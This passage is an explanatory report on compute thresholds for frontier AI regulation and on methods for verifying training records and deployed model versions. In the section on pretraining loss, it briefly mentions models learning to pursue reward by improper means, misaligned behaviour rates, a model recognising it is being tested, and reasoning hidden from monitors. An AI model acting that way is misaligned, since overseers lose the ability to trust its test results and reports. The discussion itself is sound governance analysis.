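The EU includes all three. Recital 111 of the AI Act, a passage that explains how to read the law, counts computing for activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as synthetic data generation. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but doesn't mention synthetic data. Company D could therefore report 8.1 × 10^25 and argue that Model M 2.0 is not a "frontier model" in California. The state could reply that producing the training text is part of training. Even if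 synthetic data is counted, a pretraining utilisation of 38 per cent instead of 40 would bring the total down to 9.9 × 10^25, just below the threshold.

These proportions are plausible. The research group Epoch AI estimates that generating synthetic data for phi-4, a small Microsoft model, took about a quarter as much computing as pretraining it, though it calls phi-4 an extreme case. It also says that computing for reasoning training, a form of reinforcement learning, had been growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total for frontier models.

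### Seven principles for counting

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles that would make it harder for developers to choose a convenient total. The most demanding is to count everything the developer spends on developing the model, including data preparation, the training of any "teacher" model the new one learns from, and versions that were trained and rejected. They cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose outputs helped to train V3.

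Others would count less computing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, recommends leaving out discarded versions and repeated calculations. Erben and colleagues would count the computing that contributes directly to the deployed model's parameters, which also seems to leave out rejected versions. If Company D had used 2.5 × 10^25 operations to train an earlier version of Model M 2.0 that it then abandoned, Casper and colleagues' rule would put the model above 10^26 even without the synthetic data.

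The second principle exempts from the compute count open resources that the developer got free from others, such as a model anyone can download. The amount of compute used to make such a model may be unknown, and its capabilities are already available to everyone. A developer could abuse the exemption by openly releasing a half-finished model and then building on it without counting the earlier compute, so regulators may want to count anything the same developer released in, say, the previous six months.

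The third principle exempts work done only to reduce risks to society, so that a company isn't penalised for training its model to refuse criminal requests. But much training makes a model both safer and more useful, and developers have an incentive to call as much of it as possible "safety" work. Casper and colleagues would therefore require an auditable justification for each exemption.

Under two more principles, developers may use reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, for example when they buy answers from another company's model, and must produce an itemised report that explains their estimates and exemptions. For Model M 2.0, this report would probably be more useful than any particular counting rule, because it would list the 2 × 10^25 for synthetic data separately and a regulator could decide whether to include it.

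Under the last two principles, the law should have separate triggers for cost and compute, because a developer can lower one by raising the other. Text written by people is expensive but uses almost no compute, and a developer can save money by generating text by machine instead, which uses a lot. Regulators should also update the thresholds and counting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

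### Four ways to gain capability below a threshold

A developer can also report training compute honestly and still keep a capable model below a threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways to do this.

Fine-tuning is the simplest way to avoid a compute threshold. A developer can take a model trained below the threshold and fine-tune it with an amount of compute that is also below the threshold. If the law doesn't add the two amounts together, it won't cover the model even when the total exceeds the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos found that fine-tuning produced a statistically significant performance gain of about 2 per cent once it reached 14.4 per cent of the original training compute, and they recommend counting it above 15 per cent. For the first Model M, 15 per cent would be 4.5 × 10^24 operations. They were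 writing about President Biden's executive order, which was unclear on whether fine-tuning counted. SB 53 has since closed this gap in California by counting all fine-tuning by the developer.

Model reuse is harder to deal with. In distillation, a "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher", which takes far less computing than learning from scratch. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the computing. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation reduces the computing needed by up to about tenfold and recommend that regulators take this into account, so a student trained with 3 × 10^24 operations might count as a model of up to 3 × 10^25. Counting the teacher's own training, as Casper and colleagues propose, would be more exact when the same company made both models. It doesn't work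 when the teacher is somebody else's open model, because their second principle exempts the computing used to train such models.

Model expansion means adding parameters to a trained model and continuing to train it, instead of training a larger one from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this reduces training compute by 20 to 76 per cent. With a 76 per cent reduction, a model that would have needed 4 × 10^25 operations needs 9.6 × 10^24, just below the EU's threshold.

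Developers can also move computing from training to inference by letting the model work longer on each answer. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is usually optimal can make up for using about 100 times less training compute. They recommend that regulators take inference into account, though a developer can't know before launch how much computing its customers will use. They caution that their estimates for all four techniques come from experiments designed for other purposes.

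Longer reasoning can let a model perform well while its training compute stays below a legal threshold. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi estimates that DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's threshold, yet it matched the reported performance of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. He proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget customers can select, and that evaluators test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. Model M's certificate could make that maximum a condition of use. Changing the budget leaves the weights unchanged, so neither the training record nor a hash of the model would show that customers were running it with 50 times the budget Body B used in its tests.

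### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Until late 2026, critics of the 10^26 threshold mostly had to argue from models like R1 and from estimates. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. He also said that public estimates of their training compute were typically too high. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post, Kaplan attributed this to better algorithms and thought a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26. Compute would still matter a great deal, but much of it would go into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

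The counting problem affects this disclosure too. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. This doesn't settle whether the figure also includes synthetic data. If it doesn't, some of these Claude models could be above 10^26 under the EU's counting method.

A model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations isn't a frontier model under SB 53, however capable it is, so its developer doesn't have to publish the report that the law requires at release. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said relying on 10^26 alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic had supported 10^26 in California as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended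 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation more credible.

Lowering the compute threshold would only help for a while. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithms were becoming about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations this year would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after.

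The disclosure also showed how little outsiders can work out for themselves. In a reply to backslashN, a forum member named Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of this kind, explained how he was revising his figure for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. He had assumed about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each of them:

6 × (6.5 × 10^11) × (7.8 × 10^13) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

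After the disclosure he guessed 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens for each:

6 × (4.5 × 10^11) × (2.7 × 10^13) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Both guesses are plausible. He had worked backwards from what Anthropic charges and what chips cost, and the same prices fit a smaller model if the chips run it less efficiently than he had assumed. But the first estimate is three times California's threshold and the second is below it, so a regulator with only his information could not have told whether the law applied. Nesov also pointed out that "most" models allows for exceptions, and that the largest Claude models may well have used more than 10^26.

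### Compute thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024) made the case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds*, but they did not mean them to settle how dangerous a model is. They recommended that regulators update the thresholds over time and use other metrics alongside them. They argued that training compute correlates with capability and risk, that a developer knows it early, and that outsiders can verify it. A threshold also costs little to apply and spares small developers, who can't afford such large training runs.

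Erben and colleagues took a similar view in 2025. They wanted to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny, so they advised raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. They argued that 10^25 would capture many older models that probably posed no systemic risk. Their concern about numbers was reasonable, since Pistillo and Villalobos had counted about 20 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI likewise concluded that regulators would have to handle many models or raise the threshold over time.

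That advice now looks wrong. With a threshold of 10^26, the EU would no longer have presumed that most of the 2026 Claude models had high-impact capabilities. A fixed threshold would have to rise to exclude older models that used a lot of compute inefficiently, and at the same time fall to include newer, more capable models that used less. Erben and colleagues recognised both pressures but gave more weight to the number of assessments a regulator could carry out.

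The timing argument for compute thresholds has held up better. Erben and colleagues think a company will usually know one to three weeks before the final pretraining run that its model will exceed a threshold, because it has to reserve thousands of chips in advance. No one can test the model's capabilities that early because it hasn't been trained yet.

Outsiders can verify the figure only if they can see the right records, such as a cloud company's data on its customer's workload. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could also investigate models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. In 2026 this check would have singled out Anthropic, which believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Regulators would still need the records to tell an honest developer with good algorithms from a dishonest one that left out half its training. Finding a run that a developer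 never reported is a separate problem.

A compute threshold that misses some models is tolerable if regulators can cover those models another way. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model directly. California defines a frontier model by compute alone, so a wrong or narrow count matters more there. Epoch AI suggests regulating the organisation instead of the model. This would work for a company that keeps each training run small but spends heavily on research and synthetic data.

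### Pretraining loss as a replacement

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a different measure of progress, pretraining loss. It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. For each token, the evaluator takes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

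loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

If a model gave the right token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.125 in another, the negative log probabilities would be 0.69 and 2.08, and the loss would be their average, 1.39. Perplexity is e^loss, which here is 4. This means that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity.

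As Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki did not propose this as a legal test, but it would fix the main defect of a compute threshold. If a developer finds a way to reach the same loss with a tenth of the compute, its model could fall below a compute threshold with no change in its loss. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commenter who favours loss over compute alone for this reason.

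OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models along with the proposal. Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. Capability scores have accelerated less, so a given drop in loss doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in capability.

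Anthropic responded by publishing its own loss figures and raising three objections to using loss as a limit. The first is that loss misses anything that happens after pretraining, including the effect of reinforcement learning. The table gives the figures that 机器之心 reports, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. For comparison, Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model, scores 179.4.

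| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A legal threshold at a loss of 0.89 would have covered GPT-4.5 but not o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher. Patel (2026), a researcher outside this debate, likewise notes that two models with nearly identical loss may behave very differently on a particular task. The Claude figures look much lower than OpenAI's only because each company measured loss on its own code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, explains that readers can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not the values. A legal threshold would need the same test text for every developer, and the regulator would have to keep that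 text secret so that no developer could train on it.

Anthropic's second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse. Developers normally shrink the adjustments to the weights towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. A company could change that schedule, or train the model partly towards another objective, and report a higher loss without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for pretraining loss, so this would cost almost nothing. Lowering a reported capability score costs more, because the company has to sell a worse model or lie about its results.

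This objection seems stronger for a legal threshold than for a research measure, since developers have no reason to distort a number that triggers no duties. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring developers to keep and submit the pretrained model, then measuring the model's loss itself. The regulator would then have to confirm that the developer went on to use the same model.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic considers this more dangerous because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores by improper means. Kaplan compared four Claude models that had gone through the same later training. The rate of misaligned behaviour in automated tests fell as the pretrained model got stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. He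 called the evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 may have behaved better because it was also the model most likely to recognise that it was being tested. Stronger pretrained models also carry a risk, because they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, where monitors can't read it. The objection has less force against a threshold that only triggers reporting duties than against a cap on training.

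Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with capability scores for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Article 51 of the EU AI Act allows for some of this, since it lets the Commission add benchmarks and indicators. But capability scores depend on how the evaluator sets up the test. Anthropic ran Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, so its comparison between the two companies isn't quite like for like. Nobody can calculate such a score until the model exists, so a regulator that wants notice before training begins still has to ask about compute.

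## Can a training record be tied to one particular model?

A developer can tie a training record to one model by putting a hash of the model's weights in the record and signing it. This is easy, but it does not show that the record is true. Outsiders can get better evidence from hardware that attests to what it ran, from rerunning part of the training, or from zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a claim without revealing anything else. The evidence generally gets stronger in that order. However, researchers have demonstrated these methods only on models far smaller than frontier models.

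### Signed hashes and AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials lists what went into a model, including the training data, settings, software and any earlier model the developer started from. Many developers already publish some of these details in a "model card", but they write the card by hand, and readers have to trust that it is accurate.

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that generates the bill of materials automatically while it trains the model. A user uploads a dataset, a model and settings such as the number of passes through the data. A worker program trains the model inside a container (an isolated software environment) and notes the software versions and the results. It then hashes every input and output file, puts the hashes in a signed record, and generates and signs the bill of materials. Anyone can later ask the platform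 to check the signatures, or to hash a model file and compare the hash with the one in the record.

The signed record uses in-toto, an existing format for documenting each step in a software supply chain. Tan and colleagues chose the same format for their training claims, which would include some settings, such as the random seeds, only as hashes. A developer could then keep those settings private but could not later claim to have used different ones.

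Generating the bill of materials took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether training took 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. This overhead would probably stay small for larger models, although hashing larger files takes longer. But Vandendriessche and colleagues ran their tests on one computer with a consumer graphics card. The platform handles only simple classification and regression tasks, and nobody has used it to train a large language model.

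The platform's role is to record training neutrally, so the record is only as trustworthy as the platform's operator. If Company D ran the platform, it would be signing its own claims. An independent operator would be more trustworthy, but would have to stop users from running their own code, which could falsify the record. Frontier developers write their own training software and run it on their own clusters, so Company D couldn't use the platform as it stands. The platform also doesn't check whether the data is harmful. It would accept a dataset doctored to teach the model something harmful, as long as the format was valid, and would record its hash correctly.

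### Hardware attestation during training

Hardware attestation uses a chip instead of a human witness. Aguirre and Millet (2024) demonstrated this in *Verifiable Training of AI Models* with Trusted Platform Modules, small security chips already on most servers' motherboards. The project was a collaboration between the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and Mithril Security, a security company.

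When a server running AICert starts, it hashes its firmware, its operating system loader, and other important system files, and a security chip stores the results. If someone has changed any of these files, the stored values will differ from the expected ones. AICert then adds hashes of the training code, the data and the final weights to this chain, and the chip certifies the result. A verifier who knows the expected values can conclude that a machine with unaltered software used that code and data to produce those weights.

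The 2024 demonstration covered only fine-tuning, ran only on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and had not been audited by an outside party. Vandendriessche and colleagues add that AICert gives only a coarse view of what happens during training.

Other systems train the model inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering it. This slows training, and Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) warn in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* that clients lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracts the attestation key from even one chip. With the key, the attacker could sign a statement about training that never took place.

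A verifier therefore has to trust the chip maker's design, firmware and handling of keys. That may be reasonable for a certification body checking a company in the same country, but harder for a government checking a rival that makes its own chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, notes that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation. He suggests that inspectors examine a sample of chips for physical damage, since most such attacks leave traces. He also recommends open-source designs for the security component, such as Google's OpenTitan, so that governments can look for back doors themselves. They would still need assurance that the factory had followed the published design.

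### Rerunning part of the training

A verifier can rely less on the chip maker by repeating some of the training. Repeating all of it would take as much computation as the original run, so Shavit proposes checking short segments. The developer would keep a "training transcript" containing the settings, the random seed, the training data in order of use, and checkpoints saved at regular intervals. Training software uses random numbers, for example to set the initial weights, and the seed lets the verifier reproduce them.

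To check a segment, the verifier loads one checkpoint, Wᵢ, and trains it on the next k batches of data in the recorded order. This produces the verifier's own version of the next checkpoint, W′ᵢ₊ₖ. The segment passes if the two versions are close enough:

‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε

The double bars denote the distance between the two sets of weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The tolerance ε is the largest distance the verifier will accept.

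The verifier needs a tolerance because computers round their results, and the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits. If it adds 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right, it gets 1.00, because each small number disappears in the rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Different types of chip split long sums in different ways, so they can produce slightly different weights from the same data. These differences grow as training continues.

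Checking segments can still take a lot of computing and storage. Suppose Company D saved 1,000 checkpoints while pretraining Model M 2.0, which has 400 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, each checkpoint would take up 800 gigabytes, and all 1,000 would take up 800 terabytes. The real total would be higher, because the verifier also needs the optimiser state, the running averages that the software uses to decide how far to adjust each weight. Rerunning 60 of the 1,000 segments would take 6 per cent of the original computing, or about three and a half days on all 20,000 chips. Saving ten times as many checkpoints would cut the time for 60 segments to about nine hours but require ten times the storage.

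The verifier would also see Company D's data and weights. Shavit suggests doing the work on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world.

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed checking segments in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) so that developers could prove they had trained a model that someone else claimed to own. They argued that forging a training record would take at least as much work as training the model, but other researchers soon published ways to forge records that passed the check with less work than honest training. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this weakness to rounding differences, since a verifier who accepts approximate matches to allow for these differences can also be fooled by some forged records.

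In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) responded with a combination of tests. Their verifier selects suspicious segments of training, adds some random ones, retrains them all and compares the weights. They reported that this caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature. One test relies on models temporarily overfitting the data they have just seen, which may not always happen.

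A developer that has broken a regulator's rule is a more capable forger than Jia and colleagues had in mind, because it has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to spend more than the original cost of training to hide what it did. Shavit therefore proposes two restrictions. First, every run would have to start from random weights generated from a short seed, so that a developer could not report one long run as several short ones, each below a compute threshold. Second, the developer would have to register a hash of its settings and data before training began. This is difficult for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates much of its data during training.

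### Repairs to re-execution

Srivastava and colleagues found a way to remove the tolerance. The trainer and the auditor both compute at a higher precision than the model needs and then round the results, which removes most of the differences between chips. Occasionally a result falls so close to a rounding boundary that one chip rounds up and the other rounds down. The trainer records which way it rounded in these cases, and the auditor rounds the same way.

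With this method, three types of Nvidia chip produced identical weights, so the two sides could compare hashes. If the final hashes differ, they compare the hashes from halfway through the run, then from halfway through whichever half contains the disagreement, and so on. With 100,000 checkpoints, about 17 comparisons would find the step at which they diverged. However, the auditor has to retrain the whole model, and the largest model tested had only 117 million parameters.

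Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, deal with forgery by controlling when the developer learns which segments the verifier will check. The developer hashes the checkpoints from each pass through the data and combines the hashes in pairs until only one remains, a structure called a Merkle tree. It publishes this last hash, the root, which commits it to all the checkpoints without revealing them. The verifier then draws segments at random. If the developer fabricated a share s of the segments and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is at least:

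1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

If Company D fabricated 5 per cent of its segments, 60 checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing it. If it fabricated only one segment in 10,000, the same 60 checks would find it less than 1 per cent of the time. Spot-checks are therefore likely to catch a largely invented run but can easily miss a brief change, such as a few batches of doctored data. These probabilities also hold only if the draws stay secret until the developer has committed the whole run. Drawing segments after each pass lets the developer delete old checkpoints sooner, but weakens this guarantee.

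The SciCheck experiments used networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Checking took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computing time as training the model once, mostly because the verifier trained a reference model and compared statistics from the two runs. This comparison could not distinguish honest runs from fabricated ones that replayed genuine statistics. A spot-check that reran segments of the training could, and it took less than 1.5 seconds, so a verifier of a large model would probably do only the spot-check.

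*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reports the largest test so far, on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. Liu and Sharma moved most of the checking to the developer's own machines. After every update, their software reduces the weights to a much smaller set of numbers and hashes it to make a fingerprint, and it also hashes the batch of data. The fingerprint after one update must match the fingerprint before the next, which makes it hard to insert an unrecorded change. The software replays about 1 per cent of the updates, chosen at random, to check that the declared procedure gives the recorded result.

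For the 2-billion-parameter model, this increased training time by at most 19 per cent and memory use by at most 11 per cent. The software has about a 1 per cent chance of replaying any single altered update, but if 460 updates are altered, it has about a 99 per cent chance of replaying at least one. In Liu and Sharma's tests, the system also detected undeclared data that a trainer had added to the run, which Choi and colleagues' method could not do reliably. Body B could use such a record to look for its test questions in Model M's training data, although a paraphrased question would have a different hash.

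The weakness is that the checking program runs on a machine the developer controls. Liu and Sharma's formal proof assumes that some secure form of attestation protects the program. Their faster, practical version disguises the program's code and assumes that the developer can't alter or imitate it. This may be enough for academic leaderboards, one of the uses they have in mind. A company with a billion-dollar product at stake would have skilled engineers and a much stronger reason to break the disguise.

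### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

Company D could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its declared training procedure turned a specific secret dataset into a specific secret set of weights. Body B would see only a short commitment to each, similar to a hash, and would not have to rerun the training or trust a chip maker.

To make such a proof, software turns the computation into a very long list of equations. The developer commits to all the numbers in them, and the verifier tests random combinations of the equations. A false claim has a negligible chance of passing. Checking the proof is quick, but producing it takes far longer than the original computation.

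*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system that proves complete training steps, takes about 15 minutes per step on VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. Srivastava and colleagues report 22 minutes for a batch of 16 inputs. Even at 15 minutes per step, proving 100,000 steps one after another would take almost three years.

Other researchers have reduced the computing time by proving something simpler. *zkDL* (2023) describes a system that proved each training step of a 10-million-parameter network in less than a second. The prototype in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves only changes to an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the rest of the model fixed. It took about 17 seconds per step for a small adapter and 31 seconds for one twice the size. A laptop could check the final proof for the whole run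 in about 0.2 seconds.

Liang and colleagues call their system a proof of training, but it proves the finished model's test score instead of the training. The developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some test text, and the developer proves the model's score on it. Because the developer commits first, it can't adapt the model to the test. Proving took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, counting only the operations that the prototype covers.

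This could tie the test results to one set of weights, but it would not support the compute figure on Model M's certificate. The proof applies to a copy of the weights that the software has converted to whole numbers, so Body B would still need separate evidence that this copy came from the file whose hash is on the certificate.

### A blueprint for frontier pretraining

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimated that zero-knowledge proofs would add about 500,000 times the cost of training. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that a different design could bring the extra cost to the developer below 10 per cent. They would check a random sample of the chips' actual arithmetic, whereas earlier systems convert the model to whole numbers and so prove a slightly different computation. Their plan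 has four steps:

1. Before training, the developer publishes one hash that covers the model's design, the training data and the initial weights.
2. The auditor picks random examples from the data. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the declared design.
3. During training, the chips hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step. Devices that the auditor has installed on the network hash the messages passing between the machines.
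4. The auditor picks a step to check. The developer reruns it from saved weights and proves that a random sample of the results matches the published hashes and the declared design.

The auditor's network devices are essential because the developer produces all the other hashes. Without the devices' independent hashes, the developer could invent a consistent set for a computation that never took place. The auditor also needs a larger sample to detect errors that affect fewer entries. A sample of 4,605 entries from a table of results has about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of missing an error that affects 1 per cent of them. If the error affected only 0.1 per cent, the auditor would need a sample about ten times as large for the same chance of missing it.

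The plan could also enforce a compute threshold. Each proof would include a running total of FLOP, and the developer could not complete a valid proof if the total exceeded its declared limit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking for hidden compute would cost only $15,000 to $25,000, because attempts to hide it are easy to spot. A larger model has larger tables of weights, and extra steps produce extra network traffic. If a developer trained on twice as much data as it declared, half the batches would contain undeclared data, and checking seven random batches would reveal this 99 per cent of the time.

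So far, the authors have measured only some of the costs, and most of the system does not exist.

| Part of the plan | Status in June 2026 | Cost or target |
|---|---|---|
| Making training exactly repeatable | Measured on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight chips | 1.6–8.2% more training time |
| Hashing intermediate results | Estimated for an improved version of the software | 0.5–1.5% more training time |
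| Proving the steps that the auditor challenges | Estimated | About $326,000 for a $100 million training run |
| Open-hardware network device | Not yet built | Must hash at least 400 gigabits per second |
| Proof of a full training step for a language model, in the chips' own arithmetic | Never demonstrated | First target is a model with 1 million parameters |

The authors list thirteen open problems and estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. The estimate seems optimistic, since it depends on progress on many problems at once. The authors call the proof in the last row of the table the riskiest milestone, because its failure would mean redesigning the whole protocol. *zkDL* doesn't settle whether that proof will work, since its 10-million-parameter network used whole-number arithmetic.

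The plan covers only the pretraining of dense models, in which every token passes through the whole network. It leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and training across several data centres, all of which are common in frontier AI development. Even if Model M 2.0 were dense, the plan would cover only about 41 per cent of the computing used to develop it.

Faulty hardware is another problem. Chips occasionally produce a wrong result without reporting an error, about once in every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. Training the first Model M took about 20.7 million chip-hours, so it probably included between 200 and 2,000 such errors. An auditor who found one could not tell from the error alone whether it was accidental or deliberate.

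### What Body B could write on Model M's certificate

The table shows what Body B could truthfully write about the first Model M if Company D had used each method. The second and fourth rows assume that the method worked for a run on 16,000 chips, which nobody has shown.

| Method | Statement on the certificate | What the reader has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed hash | "Company D states that it trained the model with hash 7c1e90ab using 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP." | Company D |
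| Hardware attestation | "Machines running the listed software took the listed data and produced the model with hash 7c1e90ab." | The chip maker, and the physical security of the machines |
| Re-execution | "Body B reran 60 randomly chosen segments of the run that produced this model. All matched within the tolerance." | That the tolerance was too small to allow a forgery, and that the other segments were similar |
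| Zero-knowledge proof | "Company D proved, for randomly chosen steps, that it followed its declared procedure. The declared run used no more than 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP." | The proof software and the auditor's network devices |

All four statements describe a single training run. They leave out any computing Company D used to produce synthetic data or train versions it later abandoned.

Company D had already finished training Model M when it applied for the certificate, which limits its choices. It can still sign a hash. It can offer segments for rerunning only if it kept the checkpoints, the data order and the seeds. Even then, it has had time to prepare a false set unless it published hashes of the checkpoints during the run. It cannot use hardware attestation or the zero-knowledge blueprint, because both have to be in place when training starts. If Body B wants more than a signature for Model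 M 2.0, it has to tell Company D before the run begins. At a minimum, it could ask Company D to publish a hash of each checkpoint as soon as the software saves it, which would take very little effort and make later spot-checks much harder to cheat.

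## Is the system in use the one that was approved?

Model M's certificate identifies a file by its hash, but clinics don't use the file directly. They send letters to a service that Company D builds from the weights, a system prompt (instructions that the company places before every request), any tools the model can call, a safety filter and a limit on how long the model may reason. Company D can change any of these and still call the service "Model M". After many such changes, the file's hash would still match the certificate.

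| Change by Company D | Hash of the weights file | Effect on Model M's certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the model for two more weeks | Changes | The certificate covers a different file |
| Compresses the weights from 16 bits to 4 | Changes | The certificate covers a different file |
| Loads an adapter (a small set of extra weights) beside the main file | Stays the same | None stated |
| Rewrites the system prompt | Stays the same | None stated |
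| Lets the model search patient records | Stays the same | May go beyond the approved use |
| Replaces safety filter 2.3 with 2.4 | Stays the same | Breaks a condition of use |
| Multiplies the reasoning limit by ten | Stays the same | None stated |

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how nine AI developers document changes to their models. Seven published safety measurements, but none gave outsiders a way to check that the version answering a request was the version tested. Only Anthropic named the exact version that its safety report covered, but some figures in that report were the highest scores across several internal versions. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases.

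Developers don't intend every change to their systems. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot on X. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that stopped its service from choosing the most likely tokens. For weeks, the service answered some English questions with text containing Thai or Chinese characters. A fault like this can occur without any change to the weights the developer tested.

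### The Llama 4 leaderboard case

In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its high score on LMArena, a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Malik (2025), in *Meta Fudging Facts Again. This time about AI*, pointed out that the model ranked second on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released. In a statement reprinted by Willison (2025), LMArena confirmed that the tested model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer.

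Meta had partly disclosed the difference. Its announcement, which Willison also quotes, attributed the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". According to The Decoder (2025), LMArena's data showed that this version wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

Meta also had many versions to choose from. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found 27 private Meta models on the main leaderboard, or 43 including the leaderboard for models that handle images. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that "results were fudged a little bit".

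The votes on LMArena were genuine, so checking the test results would not have revealed that the version of Maverick tested there differed from the one released for download. If LMArena had required a hash of the tested weights and published it beside the score, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have hashed their copy and seen that the two didn't match.

### Which changes end an approval

A certificate needs a rule for which changes require new tests. If a company had to repeat every test after every small update, it would either stop fixing faults or stop reporting its updates. EU and US law offer two approaches.

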